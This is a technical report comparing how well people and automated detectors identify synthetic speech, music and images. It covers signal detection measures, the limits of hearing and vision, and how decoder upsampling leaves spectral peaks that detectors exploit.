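# Human and machine detection of synthetic media: what people fail to notice and whether detectors do better

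## What is compared, and how detection is scored

Synthetic media is sound, images or video that a generative model (a program that has learned from large numbers of recordings or pictures) has produced in whole or in part. A deepfake is synthetic media that imitates a real person or event. The same technology is used for voice assistants and accessibility tools as well as for fraud and disinformation, so it matters who can tell synthetic items from real ones. This report compares people, who judge by listening and looking, with detectors, which are programs that label an item real or synthetic. Both depend on artefacts, the measurable traces that generation leaves in its output. An artefact can be present even if nobody can hear or see it.

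*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes cases such as the robocalls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice during the 2024 US primary elections. Most voice generators end in a vocoder, which turns a compact description of the sound into a waveform, and vocoders tend to leave faint but systematic patterns. RawNet2, a neural network detector that takes the raw waveform as input, can learn these patterns.

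Mahara and Rishe's *Methods and Trends in Detecting Generated Images* (2025) lists irregular texture, unnatural edges and inconsistent colour among the common artefacts in still images. Nataraj and colleagues built a detector in 2019 that tabulates how often each pair of pixel values occurs side by side in the red, green and blue layers of a picture, then uses a neural network to classify the picture as real or generated from those tables. Video also contains movement, and the detector in *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes* (2026) uses the way a face moves to identify deepfakes. It is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote on the answer.

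### A recording as a list of numbers

Sound is a variation in air pressure. To digitise it, a converter measures the signal from a microphone at regular intervals. Each measurement is a sample, and the number of samples per second is the sampling rate, in hertz (Hz, times per second). A pure tone is a wave that repeats a fixed number of times per second. To record it, the converter needs at least two samples in each cycle, one on the upswing and one on the downswing, as the textbook chapter *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* explains. So the highest frequency a recording can hold is half its sampling rate, a limit called the Nyquist frequency. Unless a filter removes them first, higher frequencies appear in the data as lower frequencies that were not in the original sound.

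Telephone networks pass only frequencies below 4,000 Hz, so 8,000 samples per second are enough for telephone speech. Good-quality speech needs a higher rate, usually 16,000, because consonants such as /s/ have substantial energy above 4,000 Hz, according to Aalto University's *Waveform*. Compact discs use 44,100 samples per second, which captures frequencies up to 22,050 Hz. An artefact at 10,000 Hz can therefore be present in a disc-quality file but missing from a copy sampled at 16,000 Hz, where neither a person nor a machine could detect it.

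The samples show how pressure changes over time, while a spectrum shows how much of each frequency the same stretch of sound contains. To compute a spectrum, a program multiplies the recording, sample by sample, with a sine and a cosine wave of one frequency and adds up the products, then repeats this for the next frequency. A large total means that the recording contains much of that frequency. The steps between frequencies equal the sampling rate divided by the number of samples, according to an explainer from the University of Erlangen. At 16,000 Hz, a block of 1,000 samples gives steps of 16 Hz, and a block of 10,000 gives steps of 1.6 Hz. But 10,000 samples last more than half a second, and the spectrum does not show when within that time anything happened. The common compromise is a spectrogram, which sets the spectra of many short slices side by side.

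Images are sampled the same way, but across a surface. Their frequencies are measured in cycles per pixel. Each cycle needs at least two samples, so the limit is half a cycle per pixel, and the finest pattern an image can hold is a row of pixels that alternate between light and dark. Low frequencies carry broad shading, and high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp edges.

### Why percent correct misleads

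On a test of 90 real clips and 10 synthetic ones, someone who answers "real" every time scores 90% without detecting any fakes. Equal numbers of each would cut that score to 50%, the same as guessing. But a score would still depend on both how well the judge can tell real clips from synthetic ones and how readily the judge calls a clip fake.

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well a judge can tell real items from synthetic ones from how readily the judge answers "synthetic". *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes the theory's assumptions. Every item produces some inner impression, here an impression of fakeness, and the judge answers "synthetic" whenever the impression exceeds a cut-off. Real items sometimes seem fake and synthetic ones sometimes seem real, so the impressions form two overlapping bell curves. Judges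 can also differ in their cut-offs. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that radiologists classified the same X-ray differently, and researchers later found that part of the disagreement came from where each radiologist put the cut-off.

With "synthetic" as the thing to detect, a hit is a synthetic item that the judge calls synthetic, and a false alarm is a real item that the judge calls synthetic. The hit rate is the share of synthetic items that are hits; the false-alarm rate is the share of real items that are false alarms. Two formulas turn these rates into sensitivity (d', pronounced "d-prime") and criterion (c):

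d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d' of 0 means the two curves coincide, and larger values mean they lie further apart. A c of 0 means no lean towards either answer, a negative c means a lean towards "synthetic", and a positive c means a lean towards "real".

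Now suppose a judge catches 80% of the synthetic clips and wrongly condemns 30% of the real ones. Then z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.30) is −0.52, so d' is 0.84 + 0.52, or about 1.37 before rounding, and c is −(0.84 − 0.52)/2, or about −0.16. This judge separates the clips moderately well and leans slightly towards crying fake. Keep the ears exactly as they are and move only the cut-off, one standard deviation from neutral in either direction, and the scores look like this:

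| Judge | Hits | False alarms | d' | c | Balanced accuracy | Percent correct, 10 fakes in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 | 75% | 71% |
| Leans to "real" | 37.6% | 4.6% | 1.37 | 1.00 | 66.5% | 90% |
| Leans to "synthetic" | 95.4% | 62.4% | 1.37 | −1.00 | 66.5% | 43% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of synthetic items judged correctly and the share of real items judged correctly. It doesn't depend on the mix of real and synthetic items in the test, so someone who always says "real" scores only 50%. But it can still drop by more than eight points when a judge develops a strong bias, even if their ability hasn't changed. Raw percent correct is worse, because it can rank the biased judge far above an equally able unbiased one, and no higher than someone who always says "real" without listening.

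Published results can mislead if they report only how well people catch fakes. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022), for example, training made people better at catching fakes but worse at recognising real faces, with no significant gain overall.

Accuracy on fakes alone has no fixed chance level. If viewers can't perceive any trace of fakery in a clip, they will call it fake as often as they call a real clip fake. *DF26* (2026) reports that viewers identified 25.2% of one video generator's clips as fake, but also called 24.0% of real clips fake. Those viewers were guessing, even though 25% looks much worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

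Studies also differ in which class they treat as the target. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) takes "authentic" as the positive class, so its false positives are fakes that people judged real, whereas in most detection studies they are real clips that people judged fake. Swapping the classes reverses the sign of c but does not change d'.

d' is free of bias only if both distributions are bell curves with the same spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov point out that plain yes/no answers cannot test this. It also fails when a hit or false-alarm rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. A viewer who catches 14 of 20 fakes and raises no false alarms on 20 real clips would have infinite sensitivity. One common correction adds half a response to each count and one item to each total, which gives this viewer a d' of about 2.5. The same rates over 200 clips of each kind give about 3.3, so the corrected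 figure depends partly on the length of the test. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) lists a d' of 7.01 for human viewers beside a hit rate of 70.72%. Together these imply a false-alarm rate below one in ten billion, which no experiment could measure. The likely cause is a false-alarm count at or near zero, and the 7.01 is not usable as evidence.

Detectors are usually scored with different measures, because a detector outputs a score and its operator chooses the threshold above which an item is labelled "synthetic". The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts fakes as often as it rejects real items. At an equal error rate of 5%, it accepts 5 of every 100 fakes and rejects 5 of every 100 real items. Sun and colleagues trace the measure's popularity in voice detection to the earliest benchmarks. The area under the curve covers all thresholds at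 once. It is the area beneath a plot of hit rate against false-alarm rate, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen synthetic item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. A value of 0.5 means no separation between real and synthetic items, and 1 means perfect separation.

The area under the curve and the equal error rate are fine for ranking detectors, but misleading when compared with a human percentage. The three judges in the table all have an area under the curve of about 0.83 (the formula is Φ(d'/√2), where Φ turns standard deviations back into a proportion). A detector that scores 0.83 would seem to beat the first judge's 75% by eight points, although the two are equally sensitive. The equal error rate also makes detectors look better than people, because finding the threshold where the two error rates are equal requires the correct answers, and a person has to choose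 a cut-off without them. All three judges would have an equal error rate of about 25% if someone could tune their cut-offs afterwards, but the two biased ones actually average 33.5% errors.

### What a fair comparison needs

People and machines have to judge the same items. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, ask for matched stimuli and trials, and for a task that puts neither side at a disadvantage. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, come close to this with an online listening game. Each round plays one clip, equally likely to be real or fake, and their detector labels the same clip. However, to avoid wasting rounds on obvious fakes, the game draws more often on speech generators that have fooled earlier players. This favours fakes that people find hard, and there is no reason to expect the detector's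 accuracy to fall by the same amount.

"Same item" includes the viewing and listening conditions. A detector reads the file directly, while a person may hear it through, say, laptop speakers. Few researchers report these conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Of the 49 with a human baseline, one stated a time limit and one the screen resolution. These conditions can change the result. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021), Funke, Borowski and colleagues retested a previously reported gap in object recognition and found that it did not hold under more equal conditions.

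The question has to be the same too. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, had some of their 529 participants judge single speech clips and others judge pairs. By the arithmetic above, a listener with a d' of 1.37 gets about 75% right on single clips and 83% on pairs, though the listener is equally good at telling real speech from fake in both. Other studies depart further from the detector's task. The viewers in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* decided whether the speaker was the named person, and those in *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) were not told to look for deepfakes. Watching without that instruction is probably closer to how people encounter fakes in life, but detectors are always used to find them, so the human and detector scores are not directly comparable.

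The share of fakes in the test set also affects the comparison. In *You shall not pass*, an experiment on spotting fake identity documents, changing that share shifted people's criterion but made no measurable difference to their d'. A detector with a fixed threshold keeps the same criterion whatever the share. If people judge a set that is half fakes and the detector judges one with few fakes (as in most real use), even balanced accuracy cannot correct for the difference, because people would have answered differently on the detector's set.

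The hardest condition to meet is stating what people and detectors had each seen before the test. Funke and colleagues note that people bring a lifetime of experience with faces and voices. Some participants also get practice. Some of the groups in *Warning* had a familiarisation phase, and Müller and Choong showed players the right answer after every round. For detectors, the issue is whether the test contains unseen generators, meaning those whose output was not in the training data. Mahara and Rishe check published image detectors for this, and also for whether the tests included new kinds of object and new kinds of scene. Of the nine detectors they tabulate that work directly on pixels, three pass the check for a different family of generator and one passes for new scenes.

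A detector's accuracy on its training material is almost no guide to its accuracy on new material. *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes* gives this warning when it reports accuracy on its full set of 464 items, which includes those used to train its random forest. Müller and Choong describe their detector's training data as a mix of public and internal material. The fakes they test it on come largely from public collections and cover 138 speech systems, so it is unclear how many of those systems were represented in the training data.

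## What hearing and sight cannot register

People can hear and see only part of what a recording or a picture contains. Psychologists have measured those limits for about a century, mostly with pure tones and striped patterns, and engineers use the results to design audio and image compression. The same measurements show roughly how strong an artefact must be before anyone could notice it.

### Hearing

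Textbooks give the range of human hearing as 20 to 20,000 Hz. Only young people with undamaged ears can hear sounds near the top of that range. Many middle-aged adults hear nothing above about 14,000 Hz, and the limit keeps falling with age.

Sensitivity also varies a great deal within the range. Decibels (dB) express a sound's pressure relative to 20 micropascals, roughly the pressure of the faintest 1,000 Hz tone a healthy young person can hear. Every 20 dB means ten times the pressure. The threshold is the level at which a listener detects a tone on a set share of trials, often half. According to the international standard ISO 226, the threshold is about 78 dB at 20 Hz, 26 dB at 100 Hz and 2 dB at 1,000 Hz. It falls to its lowest point, about −6 dB, a little above 3,000 Hz, then climbs to 6 dB at 6,300 Hz and 14 dB at 10,000 Hz. A 10,000 Hz tone therefore needs about ten times the pressure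 of a 3,000 Hz tone to be heard.

Playback volume also affects whether a listener can hear a faint sound in a file, because a file has no level in decibels until someone plays it. Suppose a synthetic voice comes with a steady tone 60 dB fainter than the speech, and a listener plays the speech at 65 dB, about the level of conversation. The tone then reaches the ear at 5 dB, which is well above the threshold of hearing at 3,000 Hz but 9 dB below it at 10,000 Hz. Turning the volume up by 10 dB makes the 10,000 Hz tone just audible.

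Those thresholds apply in silence. Other sounds raise them, an effect called masking. Someone who can hear a cat scratching a post at 10 dB in a quiet house may need the scratching to reach 26 dB when a vacuum cleaner is running. Sounds close together in frequency mask each other most, because the inner ear works like a row of overlapping frequency filters, and a faint tone is masked mainly by other sounds in its own filter. The filters are about 130 Hz wide at 1,000 Hz and about 1,100 Hz wide at 10,000 Hz. A loud sound can also mask a fainter one that comes up to about a fifth of a second after it or about a fiftieth of a second before it.

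The width of these filters largely explains how software can measure a trace that nobody hears. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening*, found narrow peaks near 6,000 and 10,000 Hz in speech from a generator called CosyVoice2. They computed the spectrum in steps of 0.1 Hz and compared each peak with the spectrum within 40 Hz of it. A listener can hear a tone in steady noise only when it is about as strong as all the noise in the filter around it, and at 6,000 Hz that filter is about 670 Hz wide. It takes in 6,700 times as much noise as a 0.1 Hz step, which is 38 dB more. A peak could therefore rise 20 dB above its neighbours, an obvious spike on a plot, and still be far too weak to hear through the noise.

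Speech has pauses, however, where there is little sound to mask an artifact. Pons, Pascual and colleagues (2020), in *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis*, describe mild tones that are "hardly noticeable" under noise spread over many frequencies. When they listened informally to the output of trained networks, they sometimes heard tones, especially in the silent parts. Liu and Liu compared their peaks with the nearby spectrum, not with hearing thresholds, so the CosyVoice2 peaks could be audible in pauses or not at all.

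Hearing is also weakly sensitive to phase, the point in its cycle at which each frequency component starts. A program can shift the phases in a steady sound until the waveform looks completely different, and most listeners will hear little change. However, large phase errors smear clicks and the bursts of consonants, and timing differences of about ten millionths of a second between the two ears are enough to shift where a sound seems to come from. Sun, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing AI-Synthesized Human Voices Using Neural Vocoder Artifacts*, state that people cannot hear the phase inconsistencies in synthetic voices, but they report no listening test. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptible or Not?*, tested 20 people aged 20 to 25, who mostly did not notice random phase shifts of up to 23 degrees throughout a clip. This is decent evidence that people miss small random shifts,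 but a generator's phase errors follow a pattern and may be larger.

### Sight

Vision scientists measure how fine a pattern is by the number of light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field. (A thumb at arm's length covers about two degrees.) They measure its contrast as the difference in brightness between its lightest and darkest parts, divided by the sum of the two. The contrast sensitivity curve shows the least contrast a viewer needs to see a pattern at each level of fineness. In good light, people are most sensitive at around three to five cycles per degree, where they can see contrasts of about half a per cent. They are less sensitive to very broad patterns, which is why a gradual change in brightness across a picture is hard to see. Sensitivity also drops steeply for finer patterns, and at 50 to 60 cycles per degree even black and white stripes merge into grey.

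Where an image artefact falls on this curve depends on the screen and the viewing distance. On a 24-inch monitor 1,920 pixels wide, seen from 60 centimetres, a pattern of alternating pixels has about 19 cycles per degree, and a viewer would need a contrast of a few per cent to see it. On a phone with 460 pixels per inch, held at 30 centimetres, the same pattern has about 47 cycles per degree, close to the limit of sight. If the pixels differ by only one of the usual 256 brightness steps, their contrast is below one per cent, and the pattern would be invisible on both screens. Enlarging the picture eightfold moves the pattern to the most sensitive part of the curve, where it may become barely visible.

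People see colour in less detail than brightness. When stripes differ only in colour, the finest that people can make out have about 10 to 12 cycles per degree, roughly a fifth of the limit for light and dark stripes. JPEG files usually exploit this by storing a brightness value for every pixel but only one colour value for every four. The pixel-pair detector that Nataraj and colleagues built can use colour detail that no viewer can resolve at normal size.

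Texture hides faint detail in pictures, much as noise hides faint sounds. A strong pattern hides a weaker one of similar fineness and direction, so grass or hair can hide speckle that would be obvious in a clear sky. When the strong pattern's contrast rises tenfold, the weaker one typically needs about four times as much contrast to stay visible.

### Three reasons for not noticing

People can miss an artefact because it is out of range (the ear or eye cannot register it), hidden (within range but too faint or masked), or unrecognised (perceived but not taken as a sign of synthesis).

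Few artefacts in synthetic sound fall outside the range of human hearing. Many speech detectors work on recordings sampled at 16,000 Hz, which contain nothing above 8,000 Hz, and a listener with normal hearing can hear tones up to that frequency. Higher sampling rates allow some exceptions. One detector of generated music, in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), uses peaks between 5,000 and 16,000 Hz, and many older listeners cannot hear the top of that band. Hearing loss also narrows the range. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) compared deaf, hard-of-hearing and hearing people, and the groups differed most on clips where only the sound was fake.

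Artefacts that people may not hear or see include small phase errors, narrow frequency peaks beneath speech and faint pixel patterns. Whether people notice them depends on the volume, the zoom and the surrounding sound or image. Audio watermarks such as SynthID and AudioSeal use the limits of hearing too, and are designed to be inaudible to people but readable by a matching program.

The best evidence that people hear artefacts without recognising them comes from training. The survey by Sun and colleagues describes work in which undergraduates learned to listen for pitch, pauses, breaths and the bursts of consonants at the beginnings and ends of words. After a short lesson, the students gave fewer "unsure" answers and did better on clips that had puzzled them before. A short lesson is unlikely to improve anyone's hearing threshold much, so at least some of those cues must have been audible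 already. Tones from a decoder can be audible too. *Upsampling layers for music source separation* (2021) quotes a description of them as a "high-frequency buzzing noise", and a listener who hears a faint buzz may well attribute it to the microphone.

*Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) lists five kinds of trace, each tied to a type of speech generator. The third column of this table is a judgement based on the limits above and does not come from the paper.

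| Trace | Example of a source | Why listeners probably miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pitch | Systems that join recorded snippets | Unrecognised: audible, but it can pass for a manner of speaking |
| Over-smoothed spectrum | Statistical synthesisers | Unrecognised: the voice sounds muffled, as through a poor microphone |
| Degraded phase | Vocoders that do not model phase | Hidden when the errors are small |
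| Inconsistent energy | Both snippet-joining and statistical systems | Hidden or unrecognised, depending on size |
| Steady tones | Neural-network vocoders | Hidden under speech, sometimes audible in pauses |

### Are detectors using sounds that people cannot hear?

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Hear You*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, write that the best detectors often rely on high-frequency features "imperceptible to humans". They filtered out more and more of the lower frequencies, and RawNet3, a successor to RawNet2, kept its accuracy until the cut-off reached 4,000 Hz for real speech and 6,000 Hz for fake speech. The detector evidently drew heavily on the sound above those points.

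These higher frequencies are within the range of human hearing. The hearing threshold is about −5 dB at 4,000 Hz, nearly the lowest on the whole curve, and still only about 13 dB at 8,000 Hz, the top of the band examined.

A more charitable reading is that the band is audible, but the particular traces in it are too faint or too well masked to hear. That is quite possible, given the arithmetic on narrow peaks, but Zhang and colleagues did not play the traces to anyone. They measured the strength of alterations that they had added themselves to fool detectors. These were 58.4 dB or 68.7 dB weaker than the speech, depending on the method. With speech at 65 dB, the stronger alteration comes to about 7 dB, near the threshold of hearing in silence and far below the noise of an ordinary room. The alterations were therefore probably inaudible in normal use, but this does not show whether the traces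 left by the generators were inaudible too.

They also ran the clips through DNSMOS, a program that predicts how listeners would rate speech quality on a scale from 1 to 5. For one speaker, the real recordings scored 3.26 and clips from six generators scored between 3.13 and 3.29. Two recordings can sound equally good and still sound different, so these scores cannot show that the traces are inaudible.

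One of their results points the other way. MP3 compression discards sound that a model of masking predicts people would not hear. Converting the test clips to MP3 lowered the average accuracy of their own detector, a strengthened version of RawNet3, only from 97.0% to 96.6%. A detector that depended mainly on masked sound would probably lose more accuracy. This is only a hint, since an MP3 file at a high bit rate keeps a good deal of masked sound.

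Part of the trouble may be a confusion between hearing a sound and needing it to understand speech. People understand each other by telephone without the higher frequencies, but the difference between a phone call and a studio recording is audible. *Temporal Variability and Multi-Viewed Self-Supervised Representations to Tackle the ASVspoof5 Deepfake Challenge* (2024) nevertheless asserts that removing high-frequency bands "does not significantly impact human perception". Not all detectors rely on high frequencies. One tested in *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (2026) lost most accuracy on fake speech when the filter removed everything below 800 Hz, the region that contains the pitch of the voice.

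### What it would take to call an artefact inaudible

To test whether people can hear an artefact, someone would have to play them two recordings that differ only in that artefact. A 2023 study by Sun and colleagues provides most of the material. They turned real recordings into mel spectrograms, compact summaries of the frequencies over time, and used six vocoders to turn the spectrograms back into sound. Each result has the same words, speaker and room as the original, but it still differs in everything the summary lost and the vocoder added. To test a single artefact, a researcher would therefore add it alone to a real recording or filter it out of a synthetic one.

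Listeners would then do two tasks. In one, they hear both versions in random order and, after some practice with feedback, say which contains the artefact. In the other, they hear a single clip and say whether it is real or synthetic. If they do no better than chance at both, the artefact is hidden under those conditions. If they can tell the versions apart but cannot say which clips are synthetic, it is unrecognised. The researcher can also vary the artefact's strength to find the level at which people begin to hear it. The clips should include pauses, and the report should state the volume, the headphones and the participants' hearing. The researcher must also run the same pairs through the detector, because the test is useful only if the artefact changes the detector's score.

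It also takes many answers to show that people cannot hear an artefact. If 20 listeners judge four pairs each and get 40 of the 80 right, the plausible range for their true score runs from about 39% to 61%. A true score of 61% would mean a d' of about 0.4, so the listeners could hear the artefact, though poorly. With 1,000 answers, half of them right, the range narrows to between 47% and 53%.

The closest published test is by Li and colleagues. Their 20 participants compared synthetic clips with altered copies, four clips for each of ten alterations. Besides the phase shifts, the alterations included added noise above 6,000 Hz, narrow gaps in the spectrum and coarser rounding of the samples. Participants consistently noticed only heavy smoothing of the spectrum. Most did not notice rounding to 10 bits per sample, yet it cut the accuracy of one program that identified which generator made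 each clip by 48.2%. The program evidently relied on something in the audio that a barely noticeable change can destroy.

The trace itself may therefore be hard to hear, but participants never heard it on its own or compared a clip with and without it. The test may also have been too easy to pass. In another condition, Li and colleagues rounded the audio to 8 bits, which adds a hiss about 48 dB below the loudest sound a file can hold. Speech usually averages 20 to 25 dB below that maximum, so with the voice at 65 dB the hiss would be near 40 dB, about as loud as a quiet library. On headphones, people should notice it in the pauses. Most of the panel's judgements went the other way, which suggests that listening conditions were poor or that the task did not push people to listen closely.

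*Speech Quality-Based Localization of Low-Quality Speech and Text-to-Speech Synthesis Artefacts* (2026) reports a listening test in which people heard short segments that an automatic measure had flagged as poor, mixed with random five-word segments as a control, and said whether each contained natural, undistorted speech. The random segments show how often people report a flaw in any snippet of speech. But a quality measure picks out flaws that people are likely to hear, and detectors may rely on other flaws.

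Li and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that no earlier work had separated the perceptible traces that speech generators leave from the imperceptible ones. No published experiment appears to have isolated a cue that a speech detector relies on and tested whether people can hear it.

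## How generators leave measurable traces

Researchers need to know what produces an artefact before they can play it to listeners on its own. The cause is well understood for one family of artefacts. Most generators of sound and pictures work on a compact internal representation with far fewer values than the finished file. A decoder (a vocoder, in the case of speech) then enlarges this representation into a waveform or an image, which leaves a regular pattern in the output. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts*, by Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, derives that pattern for music generators.

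### Inserting zeros copies the spectrum

Many decoders enlarge their signal with deconvolution layers, also called transposed convolutions. Such a layer multiplies the number of values by a whole number k, its stride. Mathematically, it inserts k − 1 zeros after every value, then slides a kernel, a short list of learned weights, along the result and replaces each value with a weighted sum of its neighbours.

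In a decoder layer with a stride of 8, the first step turns a signal with 2,000 values per second into one with 16,000 by inserting seven zeros after each value. A program computes the spectrum of this signal by multiplying it by waves of different frequencies and adding up the products. The zeros add nothing to the totals, so only the original values count, and these are 1/2,000 of a second apart. In that time a 2,300 Hz wave completes one more cycle than a 300 Hz wave, so both waves have the same height at every value that counts, and their totals are equal. The same is true of any frequencies 2,000 Hz apart, so the whole spectrum repeats every 2,000 Hz.

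Before the layer, the signal could hold frequencies up to 1,000 Hz. Now it can hold them up to 8,000 Hz, and copies of the old content fill the new space. (Every other copy runs backwards, so a 300 Hz tone also turns up at 1,700 Hz.)

The copies of the 0 Hz component, which is the signal's average, stand out. Network layers tend to make this average large because they usually add a constant to their output, and many pass it through a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A sine wave that swings between −1 and 1 averages 0, but after ReLU it averages 1/π, or about 0.32, as Gu, Zhang and colleagues show in *Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis* (2025). Each copy of the average is a narrow peak because the average sits at a single frequency. For example, a constant signal of ones becomes a repeating pattern of a one followed by seven zeros. This produces 2,000 clicks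 a second, with energy only at 0 Hz, 2,000 Hz and multiples of 2,000 Hz.

When a layer with stride k raises a signal's sampling rate from f to kf, peaks can appear at 0, f, 2f and so on, up to half the new rate, kf/2. That makes ⌊k/2⌋ + 1 possible peaks, where the brackets mean rounding down. With k = 8 and f = 2 kHz, there are five, at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 kHz. The peak at 0 kHz was already there, so the layer has added four.

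### What the kernel can remove

The second step could in principle remove the peaks created by the first. Sliding a kernel along a signal multiplies each frequency component of the signal by some factor. Afchar and colleagues point out that kernels typically have 3, 5 or 7 weights, while a second of music may have 48,000 samples. With so few weights, the factors can only vary smoothly across the spectrum, so the kernel raises or lowers broad regions and is unlikely to cancel every peak.

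Some kernels do cancel the periodic pattern, so "unlikely" is the least precise word in the derivation. For example, a layer with a stride of 8 and eight equal weights holds each value for eight samples, so a constant input stays constant. Liu and Liu give the exact condition for a stride of k. When the weights are split into k groups by taking every kth one, a constant input stays constant only if all the groups have the same sum.

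With a stride of 2 and weights of 0.4, 1 and 0.5, the groups sum to 0.9 and 1, so a run of ones comes out as 0.9, 1, 0.9, 1. This alternation is a ripple at the highest frequency the output can hold, with an amplitude about a nineteenth of the average level. Changing the first weight to 0.5 would remove it. Training may bring the sums closer together, since a strong ripple sounds bad, but nothing in it makes them exactly equal. A layer may also process hundreds of parallel signals, each with different weights.

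This condition means that peaks can appear even when every output sample receives the same number of weights. *MUSEBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for detecting generated music, attributes the artefacts to kernel sizes and strides that "interact unevenly", meaning that some output samples receive more weights than others. An uneven overlap does make a ripple more likely. But the decoders that Gu and colleagues compared include HiFi-GAN, a widely used vocoder, with 16 weights at a stride of 8, so every output sample receives exactly two. If the sums of those weights differ between samples, the peaks still appear.

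### Stacked layers

A decoder usually has several of these layers in a row, and each one copies everything it receives, including the peaks from the layers before. Adding a layer with stride 2 to the example above gives an output with 32,000 samples per second and nine possible peaks, every 2 kHz from 0 to 16 kHz. For any stack, the number of possible peaks is half the product of the strides, rounded down, plus one. Encodec, a neural codec (a network that compresses and restores audio), has strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2, so the product is 320 and there are 161 possible peaks. In the version that runs at 48,000 Hz, they are 150 Hz apart. Each layer also adds a constant of its own, and the later layers copy that too.

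The positions of the peaks thus depend on the strides and sampling rates, which engineers choose before training, while the weights affect only the heights. If the theory is right, two networks of the same design should leave peaks in the same places, whatever music they were trained on.

However, the derivation does not show that the peaks survive the non-linear functions between layers, or that shortcuts and normalisation steps inside the network do not weaken the constant that causes them. To find out, Afchar and colleagues trained another neural codec, DAC, four times with the same configuration, twice on one music collection with different random starting weights and once on each of two other collections. The peaks fell in the same places all four times, with slightly different heights. This is good evidence that their positions do not depend on data or weights, though it covers only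 one design. The paper calls the artefacts "solely architecture dependent", which is true of their positions but too strong for their heights.

### A detector that looks only for peaks

If the peaks are the trace, a detector needs only the peaks. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* describes a detector that averages the spectrum over a whole track, which blurs the melody into a smooth slope. It then subtracts a baseline that follows the local low points, leaving only narrow peaks. It keeps the band from 5 to 16 kHz, which is above most of the melody and below the point where MP3 files stop carrying useful sound. Finally, a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, classifies the track.

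In the first test, the detector had to distinguish real tracks from the same tracks processed by DAC, Encodec or the decoder from the Musika! music generator. It correctly labelled 99.87% of the real tracks and between 99.68% and 99.97% of the processed ones, about as well as a much larger neural network in earlier work. Since each pair contained the same music, the detector could not have relied on style or composition.

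The second test used songs from two commercial generators, Suno and Udio. It is a weaker test, because the real tracks came from a separate collection and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The recordings had a sampling rate of 16,000 Hz, so the detector had to use the band from 1 to 8 kHz. Here are the shares it labelled correctly, beside those of a transformer (a large neural network) with 2,000 times as many parameters, which other researchers had tested with different real tracks:

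| Material | Peak detector | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Real tracks | 99.97% | 99% |
| Suno v3.5, in training data | 100% | 100% |
| Suno v3, unseen | 100% | 96% |
| Suno v2, unseen | 99.90% | 78% |
| Udio 130, in training data | 100% | 100% |
| Udio 32, unseen | 39.83% | 96% |

The failure on Udio 32 fits the theory if Udio changed its decoder between versions, as Afchar and colleagues suspect, but nobody outside the company can check this. The transformer scored 96% on the same songs, so they carry some other trace that the peak detector cannot use.

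The approach has held up on newer music. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, retrained the detector on Suno v5, and it separated unedited songs from real ones with an area under the curve of 1.000. It did equally well on Suno v3.5 and a version of Udio, but only with separate training for each, which is what the theory leads one to expect of generators with different strides. (Speeding up a track also moves every peak.)

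Evenly spaced peaks repeat across the spectrum, so applying a second Fourier transform to the spectrum gathers them into a few clear spikes. *MUSEBENCH* shows that this makes the trace left by JASCO, a music generator, far easier to see. It also reports that a flat signal gained ripples when passed through the upsampling step, so at least those ripples did not come from music.

### The same pattern in pictures

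Researchers noticed the effect in images first, though most of that work is now dated. In 2016, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah traced faint checkerboard patterns in generated images to deconvolution. An image deconvolution layer inserts zeros along both rows and columns, so the spectral copies form a two-dimensional grid. With a stride of k, they lie at multiples of 1/k cycles per pixel. A stride of 8 gives 0, 1/8, 1/4, 3/8 and 1/2 along each axis, the same five peaks as in the audio example.

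Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, averaged the spectra of 10,000 pictures from each of several generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns by trying to fool a second network. The averages contained grids that were absent from the spectra of photographs. By then many GANs had replaced deconvolution with interpolation, which fills the gaps between pixels with repeated or blended neighbours instead of zeros. This made the checkerboards much less visible in the pictures, but the grids remained in the spectra. A linear classifier distinguished real faces from those generated by StyleGAN, one such network, with 100% accuracy using spectra and 75.78% using raw pixels.

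One experiment tested the cause of these traces by training StyleGAN three times on photographs of bedrooms, changing only the upsampling method. A linear classifier using the images' frequency spectra was 98.24% accurate when the network repeated the nearest pixel, 85.96% when it blended neighbouring pixels, and 84.20% when it used a wider blend. Heavier smoothing weakened the trace but didn't remove it, and a small neural network could still separate the real and generated pictures perfectly.

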